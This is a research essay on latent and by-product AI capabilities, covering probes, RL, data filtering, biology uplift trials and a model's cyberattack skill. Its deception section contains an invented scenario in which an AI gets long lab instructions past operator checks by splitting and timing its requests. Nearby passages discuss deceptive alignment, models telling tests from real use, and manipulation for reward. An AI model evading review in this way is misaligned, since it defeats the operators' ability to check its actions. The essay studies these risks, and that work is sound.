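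A model may also hold information that never affects its answers. Researchers look for this with a probe, a simple classifier that detects one piece of information in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). For example, a probe might pick out faulty programs from the activations of a model that never mentions the faults. That would show the information is there, but not that the model can act on it. Altering the activations gives better evidence, as in the OpenAI experiments where strengthening a "toxic persona" pattern changed what the model wrote. If a probe finds nothing, the information may still be in another part of the model, or in a form too complicated for the probe to detect.

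In other cases the model lacks the ability, but a little more training would supply it. Testers can check by fine-tuning the model on a small set of examples, although the result depends heavily on the kind of training. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tested models on applying four text operations in a row, such as rotating a string and changing its case. Models trained by RL alone stayed below 3% accuracy, despite using twice as many tokens as models that were first fine-tuned on combined operations. That fine-tuning brought accuracy to about 40% with the full set of operations and 48% with a smaller set, and RL then raised it to about 50% and 61%. A tester who had tried only RL would have underestimated how close the models were to having the ability.

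Success in such a test is also ambiguous, because enough training can teach a model almost anything. The result means little unless the testers state how much they trained the model and whether their examples showed it how to do the task.

A latent capability is an ability that a model does not show by default but will show after better prompting, access to tools or a little more training. Information that only a probe can find is not yet a capability, though it may be part of one. Which of these methods matter depends on who might use the model. A customer of a chat service can write a better prompt, but someone who has downloaded the parameters can also fine-tune the model.

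### Senses of "precursor"

Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, explain precursors with the example of a thief who wants to rob a vault. The thief needs locksmithing skills, which require precision, good hand-eye coordination and knowledge of how locks work. At a more basic level, the thief has to be able to see or feel the vault. People use "precursor" for components like these, but also for a lower level of the ability itself, such as opening a cheap padlock, and for skills that merely tend to accompany it, such as, perhaps, repairing watches.

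Pistillo and Stix, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, count only components as precursors. They define precursory capabilities as "but for" skills, meaning "simpler skills without which a certain action is impossible". This excludes watch repair, since a thief can open a vault without knowing anything about watches. They also want to exclude lower levels of a capability, and object that the thresholds in AI companies' safety policies are such levels and not necessarily causally related skills. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, repeats the definition and describes precursors as a causally connected series, from basic skills to dangerous ones.

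Excluding lower levels is debatable. We can be fairly sure that someone who cannot open a padlock cannot pick the lock of a vault, so opening padlocks passes a loose version of the "but for" test. But opening padlocks is not a step in opening vaults. The inference works because both abilities depend on the same components, and those components are what Pistillo and Stix want developers to report.

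A more serious problem is that few skills are strictly necessary. A thief with explosives or a stolen code does not need to pick the lock. A strict definition can also leave out skills that matter. In Lenski's experiments with digital organisms, rewarding the eight simpler operations made EQU, the hardest one, far more likely to evolve, but no single one of the eight was essential, so none would count as a precursor. The NAND instruction would count, but every program had it from the start, so its presence could not serve as a warning. Pistillo and Stix also use a looser standard at one point, saying that a thief with locksmithing skills is more effective than one without. Their definition works best if we treat a component as necessary for a particular route to the dangerous ability, and then ask what other routes exist.

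Their main AI example is scheming, in which a system covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with those of the people in charge of it. They argue that a system cannot reason about the need to undermine other people's oversight unless it can reason about the fact that others can affect it. This link seems secure because the first kind of reasoning includes the second. Links that depend on how the world works, such as whether a vault has to be picked, need evidence.

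What a tester can conclude from a precursor depends on which sense of the word is meant. If a precursor is a necessary component of the dangerous ability, its absence rules out that ability, at least by that route, but other obstacles may remain when it is present. If a precursor is a lower level of the same ability, scores can show a trend, which the tester may try to extend.

A correlate is useful only while new models resemble the ones in which the correlation was measured. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that models that solved more problems within a given number of attempts before RL generally solved more after it, and suggests using the pre-RL result as a forecast that takes little compute. Other correlates can mislead. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, cites work by Kang and colleagues in which a higher score after fine-tuning sometimes went with a worse result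 after RL.

### Gradual progress in the parts, sudden success in the whole

If a dangerous ability has several necessary components, it can appear suddenly even though each component improves gradually. Suppose that a task has ten steps, that the model gets each step right with probability p, and that the steps are independent. Then

P(success) = p¹⁰

Raising p from 0.50 to 0.70 increases the model's success rate on the whole task only from 0.1% to 3%. The rate then climbs to 11% at p = 0.80, 35% at 0.90, 60% at 0.95 and 90% at 0.99. Somebody who measures only the whole task will see a long flat stretch and then a steep rise.

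This arithmetic was central to a dispute about "emergent" abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) described abilities that were absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and that could not have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. Scores on multi-digit arithmetic, for instance, stayed close to zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose quickly.

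Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the sudden jumps in ability seen in larger models came from the method of scoring. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a sum unless every digit is right, so a model that gets each digit right with probability p scores about pⁿ on sums with n-digit answers. When the researchers instead scored answers by how close they were to the correct one, performance improved smoothly with model size.

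The reply explains the shape of the curve, but the jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole answer, since a thief who gets nine of ten steps right does not get into the vault. The reply does offer some hope of forecasting, because someone who had known the components and measured them could have predicted the rise.

Later experiments support this hope in some settings. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used four unfamiliar systems of symbolic calculation, including a coded form of arithmetic and one based on Rubik's Cube. They trained small models by RL on single operations and tested them on chains of two to five. Accuracy fell with the length of the chain roughly as the multiplication rule predicts, and the correlation between the product of the step accuracies and overall success ranged from 0.69 to 0.96. These tasks suit the rule well because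 each problem is a chain of operations of the same kind. Even where the correlation is high, the product can differ from the actual success rate.

The assumption of independence can fail in either direction. Suppose p averages 0.90 because half the tasks are easy, with p = 1, and half are hard, with p = 0.80. The model then completes 55% of the tasks, rather than the 35% expected under independence. Repairing errors has a bigger effect. If a model with p = 0.80 notices every mistake and gets one fresh try at each step, p rises to 0.96 and overall success rises from 11% to 66%.

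In other cases, the rule is far too optimistic. *OMEGA* (2025) describes models trained with RL on two mathematical skills separately. They often scored above 69% on each skill, so multiplying the scores would predict about 48% on problems that needed both. In almost all cases, though, their gains did not carry over to those problems. A model that can do each step may still choose the wrong next step or lose an intermediate result.

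The arrangement of the steps also matters. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models mastered solutions that divide the work evenly between sub-problems before they mastered long, lopsided ones.

These results limit what we can conclude from Schaeffer and colleagues' reply. If a model masters the components early and learns to combine them much later, it will score well on tests of the components for a long time, and those scores won't indicate when it will gain the whole ability.

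### Habits that let training succeed

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, found that the ability to repair mistakes could determine whether a model improved much at all. They used RL to train two small models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown. In a typical problem, the player must use the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 to reach 32, which can be done with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of training Qwen scored about 60% and Llama about 30%.

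Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' written reasoning: checking intermediate results, backtracking from a failing approach, setting subgoals, and working backward from the target. Before any RL, Qwen showed all four far more often than Llama. As Qwen improved during training, it checked and backtracked more, while Llama did little of either.

So far the habits were only correlated with improvement, since the two models also differ in their pretraining data and much else. To test whether the habits caused the improvement, the researchers primed the models before RL by fine-tuning them on Countdown solutions that a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written to display chosen habits. With examples that included backtracking, Llama improved at least as much as Qwen. When the examples showed all four habits, RL strengthened checking and backtracking, which helped with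 this game, while the other two faded.

The comparison groups rule out some simpler explanations. Longer answers alone don't explain Llama's gains, because priming it with empty reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length, left it at about 30–35%. Nor did Llama need to learn correct answers from Claude, because examples with the right habits and only wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. The researchers also continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in these habits, and RL then brought it to about Qwen's level. Similar text with few signs of the habits made little difference.

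This is good evidence that the habits helped cause the improvement, at least for one game and two small models. They do not meet the strict "but for" definition, because Llama solved about 30% of the problems without them, though they were necessary for going much further under this amount of training. They are also hard to classify as either a capability or a propensity, since checking its work is both something a model can do and something it tends to do.

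Late in training, Qwen stopped writing out its checks and tried one solution after another until it found the right one. A test that counted written checks would have shown less checking just as the model was performing best.

### Whether RL adds abilities or surfaces them

Gandhi and colleagues reason that RL can strengthen only behaviour that already appears in some successful attempts. Yue and colleagues go further, arguing that the RL-trained models they examined could solve almost nothing that their base models, the versions before RL, could not. They count a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. If one attempt succeeds with probability P, the chance of at least one success is

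pass@k = 1 − (1 − P)ᵏ

and the score for a set of problems is the average of this figure.

The RL-trained models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and problems involving images when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, single-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RL, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

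RL can raise a model's average score on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and after RL it always solves one and never the other. Its average with one attempt rises from 10% to 50%. With fifty attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only one.

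A model given many attempts may also guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest solved problems. On one set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems they examined. Guessing is also unlikely to succeed in programming, where an answer has to pass a series of tests. Yue and colleagues found that base models assigned a high probability to the solutions that RL-trained models wrote, though this check covered only two problems.

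By contrast, distillation, which means fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model, produced a model that beat its base at every number of attempts. Gandhi and colleagues' priming resembles distillation because Claude wrote the examples, so it does not show that Llama already had the habits. Yue and colleagues studied fairly small models on problems with a single final answer, and they leave open whether much more RL would change the result.

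Wang and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, partly because they define capability differently. They treat a problem as beyond a model if the model fails all of 128 attempts. In their experiments, 22.6% of such problems became solvable after RL, with an average success rate of 60%. They illustrate this with a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time and therefore completes the whole task in 0.24% of attempts. If RL raises the success rate for each step to 70%, the rate for the whole task rises to 17%, which they call a new capability. But the untrained model would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts, which Yue and colleagues consider a realistic number of attempts, so by their measure it had the ability before RL. The two groups disagree about how many failed attempts show that a model lacks an ability. For safety, the right threshold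 depends on how many attempts a user can make and whether failures have consequences.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that RL teaches new skills by combining old ones. As Qu describes their experiment, the models first learned individual functions without seeing them combined, and RL then taught them to apply one function to the result of another. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) also reports that RL raised success on unseen combinations of programming skills from near zero to 60–70%, but that success stayed near zero on tasks that needed a qualitatively different kind of solution.

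Other experiments have not found this effect. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL extended a model's ability from calculations that combine two parts to ones that combine three to five, but only if fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model had the separate skills. *Select and Improve* notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

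Qu offers a plausible way to reconcile these findings by asking, before training a model, whether it ever produces a complete solution within a feasible number of attempts and whether it can perform each component separately. If both are true, RL mainly makes existing solutions more frequent. If the model has the components but almost never produces a complete solution, RL may have nothing to reward. If it also lacks components, it probably needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some that reliably performed every component still failed to improve under RL. A modest number of examples combining the components produced occasional successes, which RL could then build on. This also fits the failure of RL alone on the four text operations.

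Low scores on the components are not conclusive. Qu points out that researchers may have divided the task into the wrong components, or tested a skill in a setting unlike the one where the model can use it. If a model solves the whole task but fails the component tests, the tests are most likely at fault, unless the model has memorised the answer or found a shortcut.

The effect of RL also depends on the training that came before it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that RL after fine-tuning raised the success rate with one attempt but lowered it with 32, as Yue and colleagues would expect. When RL directly followed pretraining, the success rate rose in both cases. In Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments, which also skipped fine-tuning, base models sometimes overtook the trained ones only after more than 32 attempts, so the rise at 32 does not refute their findings.

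*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the dispute unresolved. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues against crediting RL as such. It distinguishes making a rare but reachable behaviour common from making a discovery that required search, interaction or new information, and holds that RL can be part of either.

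The kind of task a model is trained on may affect by-products more than the training method does. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on separate skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them, whereas training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills. A developer who trains a model on whole jobs may therefore strengthen many component skills without intending to teach any of them.

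### A single page of instructions

A model might fail at a dangerous task under every ordinary prompt but succeed when the prompt includes a page of instructions. The ability is latent by the definition above, because the page is part of the prompt. But if the page contained a crucial fact that the model did not know, it would be odd to say that the model could do the task all along.

Whether the ability was latent or only a precursor depends on what the page adds. If the page only tells the model to work slowly and check each step, it adds no knowledge of the task, so the ability was already present. If it lists the steps in order, the model had the components but lacked the plan. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) suggests why a plan could help. In its experiments with examples in the prompt, success depended on recognising that a task combines several skills and matching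 each skill to the right step. If the page supplies missing facts, the model lacked part of the ability and had only the capacity to learn it.

Testers can tell these cases apart with the kind of comparison Gandhi and colleagues used. They could give the model a page of the same length with no useful content, then one with general advice, then one with the list of steps but not the facts. The least informative page that works shows what the model was missing.

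If a model lacks part of an ability but a page of text in the prompt can supply it, whether that gap protects anyone depends on who can get the page. If the page is in a public manual, testers should treat the ability as available now, because any user can paste it in. If only a few experts could write the page, the model adds much less to what an ordinary user can do. Testers should therefore report the page along with the result.

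The ability to follow written instructions is necessary on this route, but it is not very informative as a precursor, because nearly every current model has it and nearly every task uses it. A more useful test would be to give the same page to a series of models, much as Blount and colleagues gave the same plasmid to different bacteria. If an older model fails with the page and a newer one succeeds, the newer model has gained something that the page does not supply.

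## The argument that dangerous abilities can arise unsought

When a newer model succeeds at a task that defeated an older one, its developers may never have tried to teach it whatever made the difference. The case for worrying about such gains rests on four premises:

1. Training a model for one end builds general skills if those skills help with that end.
2. Dangerous ends need many of the same skills.
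3. Whatever is still missing is small, or somebody can supply it later with a prompt, a tool or further training.
4. Removing the dangerous behaviour, or the data that taught it, leaves the component skills in place.

The first three premises together imply that a model trained for harmless ends may come close to a dangerous ability. The last adds that developers cannot easily undo this. Since the conclusion is only that this can happen, the premises need not hold for every skill, but they must all hold for the same ability. If programming skill carries over to attacks on software, and a small change turns a chemistry model to bad use, these two facts support premises about different abilities and do not complete the argument for either one.

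### Skills that help with the rewarded task

Predicting text can strengthen a skill that nobody specified, as in Nolfi's example of the empty chest. He asks why this happens so readily in language models, even when the skill is only loosely related to the rewarded task. Part of his answer is that prediction error is very informative, because it falls when the model gains knowledge or skill and rises when the model loses them. Text is also easier to predict than a robot's surroundings, where a tiny difference can soon have large effects, and there is a vast amount of text to learn from.

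He argues that skills acquired in this way also already work together, because each one lowers the error most when it fits with the others. For example, a model can state a fact it has absorbed when asked in plain English, which takes both the fact and a command of the language. However, skills do not combine automatically. The models that gained two mathematical skills in separate rounds of RL mostly failed on problems that needed both.

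Nolfi thinks that predicting human text can produce only abilities that human writers had, since those are enough to understand what humans write. A model could still outperform any one person by combining what many people knew. He contrasts text prediction with trial and error, through which AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, found strategies no human had known.

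Trial and error also produced a famous early example of skills that nobody had rewarded. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used RL at OpenAI to train simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a space with walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders scored +1 whenever all of them were out of sight and −1 whenever a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers scored the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare. The agents could move and lock the boxes and ramps, but they earned no reward for it.

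At first the agents just ran and chased. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to jump in, and the hiders soon learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. The researchers expected no further stages. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers were climbing from a locked ramp onto a box and riding it to the shelter, which was possible because the simulation let an agent push itself along while holding the box beneath it. The hiders then learned to lock every box before they started building. Rewarding the agents for seeing and hiding had trained them to use tools, because each side's progress changed what the other needed to do.

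An ability that looks general may work in only one setting. Baker and colleagues checked for this by training the hide-and-seek agents further on five new tasks in the same simulated world. They compared these agents with agents that started from scratch and agents that had learned to explore. Experience of hide-and-seek helped slightly on three of the tasks. On a fourth, which involved building a shelter around a cylinder, the hide-and-seek agents learned slightly more slowly than those starting from scratch and reached the same final score, even though they had built shelters in millions of games. The researchers suspect that the agents' skills were too closely tied to the original game to reuse.

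Language models show similar signs. Nolfi cites a report that GPT-4 solved 95% of forty classic tests in which a character in a story holds a false belief. He also cites Ullman, who reported that trivial changes to such tests make language models fail.

The usual reply is that tricks become less useful as training becomes more varied. When Baker and colleagues varied the play area less, the agents went through fewer stages and sometimes ended up with cruder strategies, such as carrying a box around as a shield. Pretraining covers far more situations than any game. Still, in the bug-fixing experiment at Meta, training improved some skills it did not target and left others unchanged, so variety seems to make a general skill more likely without guaranteeing one.

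A narrow trick can also be dangerous. Riding boxes depended on an oversight in the simulation, but it defeated a defence that the designers had thought final. An attacker who can exploit one common flaw in widely used software can be dangerous without being good at anything else.

### Skills that dangerous and harmless ends share

In some fields, dangerous and harmless work clearly overlap. Medical researchers routinely grow cells and copy DNA, and someone trying to make a dangerous virus would have to do both. But some of this work, such as keeping a sample sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, may be hard to learn from text. So a model that answers experts' questions about viruses could be little help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

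Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this directly. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run without the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants knew the goal of each task but got no instructions and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

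The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with access to the models did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance could produce.

However, so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

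They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks after the trial. This analysis estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Given the assumptions of the analysis, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that range, which includes a drop of up to about a quarter. The group with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The models probably helped somewhat, but a very large effect is unlikely.

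The trial supports the objection, but not quite for the reason given. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it relies on know-how that people usually learn from a mentor. But 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, as did 68.8% of the group using models. The models seemed to help most with this task, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.059). They were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A better model might not make these mistakes, since they are errors of information rather than hands-on technique.

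Some of the difficulty seems to lie in what text leaves out, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Participants also underused the models. Forty per cent of those with access never uploaded a photograph, for example, although the models could analyse images. The trial measured what novices achieved with a model's help, which may fall well short of what a skilled user could achieve with it.

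Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since models and users are both changing. But they also spared participants some of the work of a real project, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks. For now, the trial is a good reason to doubt that high scores on written biology tests translate directly into laboratory success. It has much less bearing on tasks done entirely on a computer, where a model with the right tools can carry out the steps itself.

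### How much is missing

The standard example of a small change making a useful ability dangerous comes from chemistry. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an experiment with a model that proposes new drug molecules. The model normally scored molecules lower if it predicted they would be toxic. The researchers reversed this, so that predicted toxicity raised the score. Within hours the model had proposed thousands of molecules, including known chemical weapons. The researchers did not make any of them.

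This strongly supports the third premise but barely supports the first. Urbina and colleagues had deliberately included toxicity prediction to avoid poisons, so the ability that the experiment repurposed was not a by-product. The size of the missing piece also depends on which ability is meant. Producing a list of toxic molecules required changing how one score counted, but making a weapon would also have required a laboratory, materials and the skill to use them.

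A language model may lack a dangerous ability because it is missing a fact. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. The models did badly when answering questions about the subject from memory, but well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. However, the researchers had designed these questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the passage, and they point out that anyone who can find such a passage could read it without the model. The result shows that a prompt can supply a missing fact, but not that it can replace the experience needed to use a whole body of facts.

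Further training can supply more of the missing knowledge, and its cost is easier to estimate. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the missing subjects in about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which many people could afford. The text was more expensive. They used an existing collection of 24,453 documents, whose creators had reported spending more than $200,000 on it and its accompanying tests. O'Brien and colleagues expect genuinely dangerous material to be even harder to assemble. Filling a gap in a model's knowledge can therefore take little computing time but a lot of expertise, which stops an amateur but not a well-funded group.

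### What survives removal

Developers can try to remove a dangerous ability by changing the model's behavior after training or by leaving the relevant data out beforehand. The evidence that abilities survive is much stronger for the first approach. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. It worked well at first, but the suppressed knowledge quickly came back when they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles, with no attempt to undo the protection. Models trained without the relevant documents gained nothing from the same articles, so the articles had evidently not taught the answers, and the knowledge must have been in the first model all along.

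Leaving facts out of the training data might also fail if a model can work them out from what remains. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with harmless facts. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements, each giving the distance or direction between a known city and one identified only by a label, such as "City 50337". No single statement revealed that City 50337 was Paris, but its distances from several known cities together did. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no nearby city would give away the answer.

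They then asked the models to name the place, without giving the distances in the prompt or letting the models reason in writing. The models gave the right city 56% of the time on average. In another experiment, each training example showed the results of coin tosses, and models had to learn whether a coin came up heads 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses, but the models' stated probabilities still showed which coin they had seen in 22 of 24 cases. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) compares these results to experiments in which models could describe a behaviour they had been fine-tuned to show, although the training examples had only demonstrated it.

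Treutlein and colleagues found this kind of inference unreliable, especially for complicated patterns, and thought the models of the time were unlikely to manage it in cases that matter for safety. Their tests also used special training data, whereas real clues would be scattered among irrelevant documents. GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris, including its location and food, so it only had to connect a new label to a familiar city. That is much easier than reconstructing a scientific finding absent from its training data.

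O'Brien and colleagues came closer to the real problem. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed any document containing two or more terms from a list associated with biological threats, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They then tested the models on facts related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. Because choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard four-option test, they removed questions that a model could answer from the options alone. On a harder version, in which the model judged each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than guessing, while their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

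The filtered models also largely resisted attempts to teach them the missing facts through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. That is more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier defences had withstood. Only combining this fine-tuning with passages in the prompt defeated every defence the researchers tested.

This is the best evidence against the fourth premise, but it comes from fairly small models with modest general abilities, and the tests covered knowledge of facts, not the ability to carry out a project. Larger models may be better at filling gaps. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 inferred hidden facts more successfully than GPT-3.5, although the two models differ in more than size.

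O'Brien and colleagues found no convincing benefit from replacing the missing documents with misleading texts about biological threats, and fine-tuning on such texts often raised the models' scores. They suspect that the biological vocabulary in these texts helped the models exploit weaknesses in the tests. Models may also learn less from deliberate falsehoods, since *Out-of-Context Abduction* cites work in which models absorbed less from sources that other training data contradicted.

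Filtering also seems to work less well against tendencies than against facts. O'Brien and colleagues discuss models trained on data without toxic text. After the same safety training, these models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than unfiltered models. They suggest that a precise scientific fact appears in only a few documents, whereas a model can learn rudeness, or a readiness to comply with harmful requests, from almost anywhere.

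Developers can leave papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data and still have a useful model, but they could not leave out everything that teaches programming, planning or predicting how people will react, because customers want those skills. The fourth premise is therefore most plausible for dangerous abilities that combine common skills, and least plausible for those that depend on rare facts.

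### Deception as a test case

Deception relies on very common skills. To deceive people, a system has to keep track of what they know, predict how they will react and plan accordingly. The same skills also help it write a story or assist a customer. Developers might therefore preserve these skills and train the system against deceptive behaviour wherever they find it.

One argument holds that this would fail in a sufficiently capable system, even one with no particular inclination to deceive. If deceiving its operators would help a system complete a task, that is a fact about its situation. A system that is good at finding and using helpful facts will tend to find this one too, unless something blocks every route to it.

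Suppose developers have trained an AI to abandon any line of reasoning that resembles deception. The AI designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory. Unusually long instructions are delayed because the operators stop to check them. The AI cannot reason about these checks directly, since that comes too close to reasoning about how to avoid them. It therefore treats the delays as an unexplained obstacle and restates the problem as an abstract puzzle, a method that has worked on other obstacles. The solution is to send a dozen short requests first and the long one on a particular weekday, which in practice gets the long instructions past the operators. No single step looks deceptive, and the training against deception never covered abstract puzzles.

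The story is invented and too specific to be a forecast. It is meant to show that developers could not simply train away the moves involved, because restating a problem is useful in almost every kind of work. The argument is compatible with all four premises. It relies on the claim that training builds general skills. It also extends the claim that those skills survive attempts to remove them, adding that they can recombine into the forbidden behaviour. If the argument is right, developers would have to ensure that deception really does not help the system with any of its tasks, or understand its reasoning well enough to notice when harmless steps are adding up to a deceptive plan.

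The argument is weakest in assuming that the problem-solving method carries over to a new setting while the aversion to deception does not. The experiments on emergent misalignment showed that tendencies can spread widely too, so the effects of training against deception might spread just as far. But those experiments used ordinary questions in plain language, so they do not show what would happen when a system translates its plans into an abstract form.

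A sceptical argument concerns deceptive alignment, which is a narrower idea. A deceptively aligned model has a goal that its developers did not intend, and it cooperates during training so that it can pursue that goal later, after escaping oversight. The argument puts the chance of this arising by default below 1%, even in AI powerful enough to transform society. Such a model would need four properties:

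- It pursues goals.
- Those goals extend beyond the current episode of training.
- It understands the goal that its developers intend.
- It knows that it is in training and that its behaviour affects how training changes it.

The estimate depends heavily on the order in which these develop. In pretraining, the loss scores each prediction separately, so training doesn't reward a model for doing worse now in order to do better later. Learning that it is a model in training would also do little to help it predict most web text.

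A simplified formula shows why long-term goals and awareness of being in training might not develop together either. Let g measure how far a model's goals extend beyond the current episode, and let a measure its awareness of its situation. Suppose that deception improves the training score by an amount

B = c · a · g

where c is a positive constant. Training responds to the effect of small changes. A small increase in a improves the score in proportion to c · g, and a small increase in g improves it in proportion to c · a. If both start at zero, neither increase helps, so the benefits of deception cannot get the process started.

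By the time fine-tuning begins, the model has learned from text what it means to follow instructions and behave ethically. Sceptics argue that training can direct the model towards these existing ideas more easily than it can build a separate goal. If the model has a slightly mistaken idea of the intended goal, it cannot hide the difference, because it does not know that there is one. Training will then correct the mistake through examples in which it lowers the model's score. The danger arises if a model acquires a long-term goal of its own before it understands the intended goal. Sceptics expect this to be rare, because developers would start with short tasks and because training long-term goals is difficult.

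This objection is mainly to the first premise as it applies to deceptive alignment. On this view, training does build what helps with the rewarded task, but long-term goals and awareness of training would not help at the stage when they would have to appear. The objection also applies to the third premise, since an unintended long-term goal would be a large missing piece that training is unlikely to supply by accident. It does not apply to the claim that deception and harmless work share many skills.

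The formula also shows a weakness in the sceptical argument. If a rises above zero for some other reason, longer-term goals become advantageous. An assistant that has information about what kind of system it is can give better answers about what it can do, so training may well encourage some awareness even if deception brings no benefit. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which requires at least part of this awareness. Developers also have commercial reasons to train models on longer tasks, though a model can learn to finish a long task without acquiring goals that outlast it.

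Training can correct a mistaken goal only if that goal sometimes leads to a lower score. If the people scoring answers cannot tell an accurate answer from a flattering one, a model that aims only to please them does not score lower for it. The estimate of less than 1% leaves out models that pursue high scores directly and manipulate people to get them.

The estimate also concerns a propensity combined with a particular kind of goal. A model with no hidden goal may still be able to write a convincing lie when a user asks for one, and the sceptical argument does not make that ability unlikely.

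## Whether skill at attacking software is a by-product of learning to code

Attacks on software offer a better test of the four premises than deception does. A computer can check whether an attack worked, and one developer has said that its model's skill at attacks came from training for something else.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, and gave access only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and using security holes. *Claude Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's page about the limited release, calls the model's strength in cybersecurity "a direct result of that broader capability". This means its skill in coding and in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools to work through many steps with little supervision. Anthropic reasons that a model able to understand and change complex software can also find and fix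 weaknesses in that software.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a technical account by Anthropic staff, that the company "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities, and that they followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

If that is right, Mythos Preview is a clear case of a dangerous by-product capability. Several tests have measured how strong the skill is, but its origin is much harder to check because outsiders have not seen the training data.

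### What Mythos Preview could do

A vulnerability is a security hole, and an exploit is code that uses one. Many vulnerabilities never lead to a working exploit, because modern software has several layers of defence.

Carlini and colleagues compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, on vulnerabilities in the Firefox web browser. Opus 4.6 had turned the vulnerabilities into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

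The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether the model could carry out a whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to overrun, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished any, and Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps. On these figures, Mythos Preview's seven unfinished runs averaged about 18 steps, not far above Opus 4.6's average, so most of the difference between the two models' averages came from the three finished runs.

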